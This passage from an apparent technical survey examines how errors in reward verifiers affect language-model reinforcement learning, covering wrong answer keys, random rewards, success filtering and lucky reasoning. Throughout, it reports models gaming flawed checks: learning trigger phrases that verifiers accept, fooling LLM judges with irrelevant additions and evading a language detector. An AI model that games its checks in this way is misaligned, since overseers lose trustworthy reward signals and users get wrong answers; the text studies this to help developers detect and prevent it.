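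| Accuracy with the feature | Conditional advantage | J at the start | Accuracy if the feature spreads to every response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | about +0.6 | 0.99 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10% | about −0.8 | 0.96 | 10% |

In all three cases, the recorded reward averages 1 with the feature and 0.5 without it. A developer who sees only the rewards can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

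Egashira and colleagues tested the idea by training about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the results were:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
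| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that appear with right answers spread even if they are rare at first, because training reinforces them along with the answers, and this leads to a plateau. A common phrase that appears with wrong answers leads to collapse. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases that appear with wrong answers tend to die out, because most rewarded responses don't contain them.

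These measurements would be hard to forecast from. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, and their frequencies differ only by a factor of two, yet one model ended at 2% and the other at 89%. Each phrase had only one training run. Computing a conditional advantage also requires a trusted verifier and a guess about which feature to examine, and a developer with both could fix the flaw instead.

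The same flaw can affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect. But rewarding near misses, which had only stalled the other models, made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested. Egashira and colleagues think this happened because the model could already produce nearly correct answers.

### Why models often learn around false negatives

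When a verifier rejects right answers that have some feature, a response earns reward only if it is right and lacks the feature, so the policy with the highest reward still answers correctly. When a verifier instead accepts wrong answers that have the feature, a response earns reward if it is right or has the feature, so a policy that is always wrong can also earn the maximum reward.

Egashira and colleagues tried an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every response in English. Its FNR was close to 1 at first and fell quickly. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that somehow kept the language detector from classifying its responses as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the format error. The final accuracy doesn't show that Qwen now answers English-speaking users in Chinese.

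A model can learn despite a reward error only if it sometimes produces an acceptable response. If 1% of responses are acceptable, only 4% of groups of four contain at least one, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. If the verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model can't learn from those questions.

False negatives from real checkers can also reduce accuracy. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with an ordinary rule-based mathematics checker gave 51.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% when a small model corrected the checker's false negatives. But false positives are generally more harmful. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that, for agents rewarded by models that relate images to text, false positives lowered the final training score more than false negatives did.

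### Flaws in real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately, and real verifiers don't always have flaws that a model can exploit. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes examples of verifiers with and without such flaws. When researchers trained a model against a judge that answered yes or no, 5 of 10 runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed. A logic checker that tested the predicted labels but not the rule behind them gave increasingly inflated rewards from about step 250. Language-model judges are particularly vulnerable, because short additions with no relevant content can make many of them accept a wrong response.

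A set of incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the model found no general way to write them.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit either gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. They take the division into random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues' experiment and apply it to studies that were not designed to test it.

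### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key produces both kinds of error on the same question. The verifier rejects every right answer, so the FNR for that question is 1, and the verifier rewards every response that agrees with the key. J for the question is 1 − FPR − 1 = −FPR, which is negative if the model ever gives the keyed answer. The model will often give that answer if the wrong key came from the model.

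Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys of this kind. They started with the data from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper claiming that models can learn from bad rewards. The keys in that data were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Training on them had still brought the model's MATH-500 accuracy to within 5% of what it reached with correct keys.

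Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the keys with these lists, using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes by the judge. Still, 16.4% is below the 95% Wilson interval for 8 out of 20, which is 22% to 61%, so either the first sample was unusual or some right keys remain.

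The model trained on the remaining wrong keys scored lower than one trained on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. Rewarding a model only for putting its answer in the required box worked at least as well as training on the wrong keys. The model trained on wrong keys still beat its untrained version with one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts.

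During training, the average reward was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys. Its responses also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop, in which the model earns reward for the answers it already tends to give and stops exploring alternatives.

Using random numbers as keys was worse still, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. The model hardly ever matches a random key, so J is close to zero and accuracy should only drift. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain the drop, because it gives a single accidental match in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.9.

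Zhu and Kang also tried five alternatives to plain GRPO on data with half the keys wrong. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they gave the true noise rate. None gained more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. It makes sense that the forward correction failed, because it only subtracts a constant from the reward, so the average update on a question with a wrong key still favours the wrong answer. Dividing by a single J wouldn't help either, because J is 1 for half the questions and negative for most of the others.

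Human mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset of questions in plain English, each paired with a database query that should answer it. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 of its training examples, found errors in 372 (62%), and corrected them by hand. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples, as measured on a corrected test of about 500 questions. The standard error of a paired comparison on a test of that size is around 2 points, so even the smallest gap is probably real. The forward correction again did not consistently help.

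These results seem to contradict Lv and colleagues, whose model learned well with 40% of its rewards reversed, and Plesner and colleagues, who concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of noise. If a developer reverses rewards at random each time a question comes up, and does so less than half the time, every question has a positive J on average, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same question a negative J every time.

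The measured losses are also closer to each other than the papers' conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Zhu and Kang's re-checking weakens the claim that models learn from wrong answer keys. It doesn't explain why random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, because those rewards didn't use a key.

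Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, whose usual limits are 20% above and below a token's old probability. With random rewards, upward and downward updates balance until a probability crosses a limit, and clipping then tends to push it back. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, 0.4 or 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model already tended to reason in code, and the share of its responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

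Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that training strengthens the model's memory of the test. The model could complete many MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, but no problems from a benchmark released later. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the chat template, the standard text wrapped around each question. Without the template, the untrained model already scored about as high as the trained one.

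They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the results on MATH-500, since long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in other ways too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and identifies layers that seem to trigger their recall. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

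In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the clipping term is at most one seventeenth the size of the rest of the update. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because with random rewards the rest of the update averages zero. Noise that is independent from step to step accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady bias accumulates in proportion to the number of steps, so a bias one seventeenth as large would match the accumulated noise after about 300 steps.

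As evidence against memorisation, Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. A smaller Qwen model that may also have been exposed to the test gained much less. However, they note that the Llama model's own sources showed signs of exposure to MATH-500. The results therefore suggest that memorisation isn't sufficient for a gain, but not that a model can gain without it.

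Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. In a group of G responses of which n are right, a perfect verifier gives the right ones a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G, before any division by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this to zero on average, which is a smaller loss when n is close to G. This could explain why strong models stay stable, but the average push towards right answers is still zero, so it doesn't explain why they improve.

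The dispute remains open. In the meantime, Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing any new reward with random rewards and format-only rewards, using more than one model family and problems newer than the models.

### Measuring errors on current responses

A verifier's accuracy can change even if nobody changes the verifier. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% as the models writing the responses got stronger. At 17%, its FPR is 0.83, so J is positive only if it accepts more than 83% of right responses. It also rejected 49% of right responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Because these tests compared different models and didn't follow one model through training, Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer.

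Drift is clearer when a model grades itself. One method rewards responses that agree with the majority of the model's own answers. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the recorded reward kept rising.

A developer has to check accepted responses to notice a false positive that is becoming more common. Cai and colleagues' online estimate rechecks only rejected responses, so it would never find the feature that always earns reward. When that feature is in 2% of responses, about 2% of accepted responses are wrong, and a check of 100 of them has a 14% chance of finding no errors. Once the feature is in half the responses, a third of the accepted ones are wrong, and a check of ten has less than a 2% chance of finding no errors. Small, frequent checks are therefore a low-effort way to detect the problem. The developer still has to work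 out what the wrong responses have in common, because correcting with a new overall error rate would favour the feature even more.

### Occasional trusted checks

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse with "python".

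In most cases the trigger didn't go away. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier accepted everything and gave no signal. The remaining learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

The intervals make sense in terms of average reward. If code-like responses are always wrong, a perfect check at one step in ten lets them receive 0.9 on average, far more than the model's other responses when it starts out 20% right. A check at every second step cuts this to 0.5, so the other responses receive more once they are right over half the time. Consistent with this, another experiment found that training was nearly as good as with a perfect verifier when the flawed verifier rewarded "python" only half the time it appeared. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse.

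Trusted checks can also remove the bias completely, by the same logic as a control variate. Suppose the developer sends a random tenth of all responses to a trusted verifier. For each of these, the developer subtracts the recorded reward from the trusted one, multiplies the difference by ten and adds the result to the recorded reward. A wrong response with the feature then earns 1 when unchecked and 1 − 10 = −9 when checked. Its average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the true reward, and the same correction works whatever triggered the error.

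The method doesn't require knowing the error rates or the trigger. Dividing by the group's standard deviation afterwards would spoil the correction, though. The method also adds a variance of 9 to the reward of every wrongly accepted response, which matters little when such responses are 1% of the total but a lot once they are common. Like alternation, it needs a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's flaws.

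### Stronger verifiers and repaired data

Replacing a strict rule with a more flexible model can introduce a more dangerous error. In a comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. The false positives may do more harm than the lower J, depending on whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them.

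A verifier that is more accurate on fixed data doesn't necessarily train a better model either. One specialised verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In one study, using a model to recheck only the responses that the rules rejected gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. In the same study, the model being trained learned to exploit a verifier fine-tuned to write out its verdicts, but not one that only classified responses.

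Developers can also train a judge on the tricks that fool it. In one study this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other tricks that made the improved judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong responses.

Fixing the data is the more direct remedy for wrong answer keys and weak tests, and in Zhu and Kang's study nothing else worked. One project fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for only $3.60, and another removed about half of the false positives in a set of programming problems by repairing the 18 worst test suites. But repairs need checking, because in one audit 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

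Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the 58 studies they surveyed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single seed. Researchers have audited verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks, but Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors in those verifiers affect training.

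## Training on lucky successes

Some training methods collect many episodes, keep only the successful ones, and train the policy to imitate them. These methods are simple because they need no baseline or value estimates. But discarding the failures hides how often risky actions fail. If a system gambles ten times and wins once, only the win enters the training data, so gambling appears to work every time.

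Language-model developers often sample many responses, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune the model on them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the examples of STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own explanations that led to right answers, and DeepSeek-R1, whose training uses the same step to stabilise reinforcement learning.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a related method that keeps every episode but labels it with its return. A network learns to predict the next action from the past states and actions and the return still to come. The operator then filters at the time of use by specifying a high return, which makes the network act as the policy did in episodes that ended with a high return.

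### What the filter does to the gamble

By Bayes' rule, imitating the kept episodes changes the probability of each action as follows:

new probability = old probability × (chance that the action passes the filter) / (chance that the policy passes it)

The earlier policy chooses with equal probability between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 5. The result depends on the filter's threshold.

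| Episodes kept | Share that gambled | Average reward of the imitator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 0.75 |
| Return of at least 1 | 9% | 0.95 |
| Return above 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

Both filters keep only the gambles that won, although a gamble has a one in ten chance of winning. The lower threshold does little harm because the safe action always meets it. With the higher threshold, the imitator always gambles. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 5 also always gambles, and the average return is 0.5. These proportions are exact, so collecting more episodes won't change them.

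### Which requests a policy can fulfil

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that even a request for a modest reward can go wrong. In their example, the policy that gathers the data picks each of three actions a third of the time. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, so its other rewards must average −6. The third action's reward is also random and negative on average, but it is never exactly 1.

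Suppose the operator asks for a return of 1. Two thirds of the episodes with that return took the safe action and one third took the gamble, so a policy that imitates them gets an average return of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17, whereas always taking the safe action would have returned 1 every time.

Paster and colleagues' theorem states when such a request works. A goal can be any property of an episode, such as a return of 1. A policy that imitates the episodes with that property will always achieve it if and only if, in the data,

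p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, goal achieved)

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, learning that an episode achieved the goal must not change the odds of what the environment did in it.

The proof compares the episodes in the filtered data with those the imitator produces. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities. The imitator copies the action probabilities from the filtered data, but its environment probabilities are the real ones. If the filtered data has the same environment probabilities, the two sets of episodes have the same distribution, so the imitator always achieves the goal, as every episode in the filtered data did. Conversely, if the imitator always achieves the goal, knowing that it did so adds no information about the environment.

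The property "took the safe action" passes this test, but a return of 5 fails it because the gamble always wins in the filtered data and wins with probability 0.1 in reality.

### Grouping episodes by what the agent controlled

The theorem suggests replacing an episode's return with the average return of all episodes in which the agent behaved alike. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, does this in three steps:

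1. A network sorts the episodes into groups. Training adjusts the groups so that they help one model predict the agent's actions but hinder another that predicts the environment's next state. The groups then reflect what the agent did and not how the chance events turned out. Without the requirement to predict actions, one big group would do.
2. A second network learns the average return of each group.
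3. The policy learns to predict the next action from the state and the group's average return.

For the coin-toss policy, ESPER should find one group of safe episodes with an average return of 1 and one group of gambles with an average return of about 0.5. Asking for a return of 1 then produces the safe action, and no group has an average of 5. When a group is small, luck still affects its average.

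Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their gambling example and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the training games came from a player that put every piece in that column to exploit this mistake. In a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, a player scored 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. CQL is a strong method that learns values from recorded data. The best possible average is 1 on every task.

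| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 is doubtful because elsewhere in the paper, return conditioning never averages more than 0.2 in Connect Four, and a version with a simpler network scores 0.24. ESPER did better either way, though each figure comes from only three seeds. In 2048, increasing the data twentyfold to 5 million steps didn't help return conditioning, as the theory predicts, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested returns.

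In a deterministic environment, each episode can form its own group, so ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning. The two methods did perform similarly on most of the nine simulated robot datasets. ESPER's main weakness is the grouping step, which needs a decent model of the environment and is sensitive to training settings.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, begin with a choice between a certain reward of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 takes the gamble, which averages 1. Their method instead learns a summary of the rest of each episode and conditions the policy on that. The summary may describe the agent's later actions, but given the history and current action, it must not help predict the next reward or state.

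A separate value function estimates the average return for each summary. To act, the system samples many summaries and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's true average return if the summaries meet the constraint, the data match the environment, and the networks fit the data perfectly.

Unlike ESPER, the method covers random rewards as well as random transitions. It also separates behaviours that have the same average return, which ESPER labels identically and may blend into one policy. Yang and colleagues also found a counterexample to the original proof of ESPER's theorem, which used only the latest state and action, so the theorem now requires the full history.

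An experiment in Dichotomy of Control shows how far filtering for successes can fall short. One option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the policy that gathered the data chose the better option in only 10% of episodes. Each option therefore accounts for half of the successes, and a policy that imitates them succeeds 50% of the time. Always choosing the better option would succeed 90% of the time, and the paper's method came close to the best possible result.

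Filtering still raised the success rate from 18% to 50%. If the new policy can gather fresh episodes, it chooses the better option 90% of the time after a second round of filtering and 99% after a third. These further gains depend on generating new responses each round, so a system limited to a fixed set of recordings can't improve this way.

Later methods address the problem more directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a Decision Transformer that conditions on a learned estimate of Q, which averages over the environment's luck, and another model that conditions on a learned plan. Requests can also fail for reasons other than luck. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data include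 expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action. In *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024), the throughput requested showed no clear relation to the throughput achieved. The paper tentatively attributes this more to randomness in the recorded actions than to randomness in the environment.

### Fine-tuning on responses that passed

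Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, provided success is what the designer wants. This follows from the formula above, which makes actions with above-average success rates more likely and the others less likely.

Imitating successes may barely improve a policy. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the policy chooses each equally often, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Russo shows that the new policy's relative advantage in any situation equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, and that this also equals a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. A developer can therefore detect a useless round of filtering without running a new test, by checking how much the policy has changed.

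When returns aren't just 0 or 1, the filter can keep each episode with a probability proportional to its return. For the coin-toss policy, it keeps every episode that returns 5, a fifth of those that return 1, and none that return 0. The kept data then contain two safe episodes for every gamble, so the imitator averages 0.83, up from 0.75. Each further round doubles the ratio of safe episodes to gambles again.

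Developers more often keep whatever exceeds a threshold. Russo tests this on 100 options. Of these, 99 have a mean reward of 0.5, and their individual rewards tend to be either very low or very high. The last reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. A moderately high threshold works better than proportional filtering, because the reliable option nearly always exceeds it and the others often don't. Above a certain point, the threshold favours the volatile options and imitation lowers the average reward.

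Russo's results are purely theoretical and assume perfect imitation, mostly with unlimited data. They also define success as passing the filter, so they don't protect against exploitable false positives.

Language models that only write text face no outcome luck, so the theorem of Paster and colleagues allows conditioning on any goal. A model that perfectly imitated its successful answers would pass the check every time on the training questions. But if those answers were guesses among four options, the model can reproduce them only by memorising them, and it will still be right one time in four on a new question.

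### The best of several attempts

A system can also make several attempts and keep the best. With n attempts, the highest reward from the gamble averages 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), while the highest reward from the safe action is still 1.

| Attempts | Average best payoff from gambling | Average best payoff from playing safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1 |
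| 8 | 2.85 | 1 |

With three or more attempts, gambling is the better choice. If a policy must gamble with the same probability on each of eight attempts, its average best payoff is highest when it gambles about 90% of the time, but that policy averages only 0.55 on a single attempt.

Favouring risk is right when failures do little harm and someone can reliably recognise a success. A mathematician looking for a proof that a computer can check needs only one valid attempt, and so does a programmer with a thorough set of tests. Favouring risk is a mistake when the user sees only one answer or when every attempt has consequences, as when an agent issues refunds to customers.

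Training on successes also goes wrong when the checker is unreliable. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every right response and 5% of the wrong ones. About 69% of accepted responses are then right. If the model solves the problem only 1% of the time, about 17% are right. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts a response, but not the chance that an accepted response is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that a checker's behaviour near zero false positives limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach.

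For 0-or-1 rewards, the usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 20% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 50% and the second scores 20%. With eight attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 83%.

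Training for pass@8 would therefore favour the second model. The objective weights a small improvement in p by 8(1 − p)⁷, which is about 7.5 at p = 1% but only 0.06 at p = 50%. This weighting can keep a model trying different approaches to hard problems, but it gives almost no incentive to raise a success rate from 50% to 90%, a difference that a user who gets one answer would notice.

Pass@k also gives credit for guessing. Eight independent random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but even with 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 independent random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

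### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Language models sometimes reach right answers through bad reasoning, though how often depends on the standard used to judge it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on final answers. Four people examined its solutions to competition problems and classified the flaws in those that reached the right answer.

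| Flaw | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Applies an operation without checking that it is valid | 34 |
| Makes an unsound derivation that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Tests a few cases and assumes a general rule | 21 |
| Jumps to the right result without a derivation ("miracle step") | 21 |
| Assumes something unproven that happens to be true | 18 |
| Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

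These successes are lucky in different senses. Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero is a lapse in rigour, and a solver who does it may still understand the problem. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, only by luck.

The miracle steps may come more from memory than from chance. When Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Recall was also similar on tests with very different ranges of possible answers, which is hard to explain by guessing.

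Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which the small model's right answers had all relied on unsound reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 did too. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates can't be used as estimates for ordinary questions. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and o4-mini.

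### When sound reasoning wins on average

When a reward depends only on the final answer, flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as sound reasoning. The usual reply is that sound reasoning succeeds more often, so training should favour it in the long run. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formally prove this argument for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

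Let α be the probability of a right answer after sound reasoning and β the probability after unsound reasoning. If a share c of responses is sound, then in large groups the average advantages are:

- Sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
- Unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Sound reasoning has the positive average whenever α exceeds β. In effect, the answer check is a noisy verifier of the reasoning, with a false-positive rate of β, a false-negative rate of 1 − α, and a J of α − β.

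Suppose 30% of responses are sound, and that sound responses are right with probability α = 0.9 and unsound ones with probability β = 0.25. The average advantage is about +0.92 for sound responses and −0.39 for unsound ones. A lucky response, which is unsound but right, still gets +1.12, the same as a sound response that is right, and lucky responses make up 39% of right answers. Training disfavours unsound reasoning only because it penalises the unsound responses that fail. Filtered fine-tuning drops those failures, but it still favours sound reasoning, because sound responses make up 61% of right answers and only 30% of all responses.

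Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β if a model has a bias that happens to give right answers. Training can also change β, which is an average over many kinds of unsound reasoning, by changing how often the model uses each kind. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, careless reasoning 10%, and a shortcut, such as recalling a memorised answer, 95%. The table shows what happens if the model repeatedly imitates its own successes.

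| Rounds of training | Sound | Careless | Shortcut | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 54% | 18% | 28% | 61% |
| 2 | 53% | 3% | 44% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 0.4% | 57% | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 0% | 77% | 87% |

At the start, β is 0.22, so the theorem's condition holds and sound reasoning becomes more common in the first round. By the end of that round, most unsound responses use the shortcut, and β has risen to 0.62, above α. Accuracy then keeps rising while sound reasoning declines. The argument therefore holds when unsound responses are blind guesses, which rarely succeed, but not when they use a shortcut that succeeds more often than sound reasoning.

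Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does make sound reasoning more common in mathematics. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training. On pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right answer, the original model caught up with the trained one as k grew. Other researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues then counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also right. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead for every k up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two older tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on another that included many physics problems.

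Wen and colleagues used a smaller model, with eight billion parameters, to judge the reasoning. This is a weak point, although they ran it several times per response and checked some of its judgments by hand. In their own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

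*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained a model on questions about images and rewarded it for right final answers. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning that supported it didn't change, so all of the gain came from right answers that the reasoning didn't support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that, in arithmetic, training changes the model's outputs but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

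### Filtering out lucky answers

The simplest remedy is to make guessing harder. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats a right answer from faulty reasoning as a mixture of blind guessing and a systematic preference for the right option. Adding wrong options makes blind guesses fail more often, but a model can still guess well if the wrong options are easy to rule out, so those options also need to be plausible.

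Repeated attempts also reveal guesses. Suppose a model can solve 30% of the questions, succeeding on 90% of its attempts at them, and guesses blindly on the rest.

| Filter | Share of kept questions that the model can solve | Share of solvable questions kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One right answer, four options | 61% | 90% |
| One right answer, ten options | 79% | 90% |
| Four right answers in four attempts, four options | 99% | 66% |

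Requiring four right answers removes nearly all the guesses but also discards a third of the questions the model can solve, especially the hardest ones. Repeating a question also doesn't catch memorised answers, because they come out right every time. Changing the numbers in the question catches them, because the memorised answer is then wrong.

Checking the reasoning itself addresses both guessed and memorized answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) does this by giving a second model the question and the reasoning and having it predict the answer. Mang and colleagues instead trained a grader that scores the whole solution against a list of criteria written for that problem. After training on final answers alone, at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem had both a right answer and sound reasoning 26.7% of the time. Training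 with the grader raised this to 62.6% and made miracle steps 71% less common.

Step-level graders also make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against such a grader. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, it lost 43% of its gain in reward, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another study, using a step-level grader's score as the reward for the whole response cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%.

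One way to limit this damage is to have the grader compare only responses with correct final answers, so that its mistakes can't raise the reward for a wrong answer. *Prioritizing the Best* describes a reward based on ranking the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning. After two passes through the training data with this reward, 54.7% of the model's responses had a correct answer supported by their reasoning, compared with 52.3% when the grader scored each response separately and 47.4% when the reward depended only on the answer.

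## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A developer who has trained several models usually keeps the one with the highest test score. That score probably overstates how good the model is, because both luck and quality help a model come first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs even when every score is right on average. It affects any choice based on noisy scores, including a learning agent's choice of actions.

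### Twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves twenty checkpoints of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the twenty scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The top-scoring checkpoint will therefore score about 73.7% on average, which is 3.7 points too high.

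| Equal candidates | Average overestimate of the best (standard errors) | With a standard error of 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
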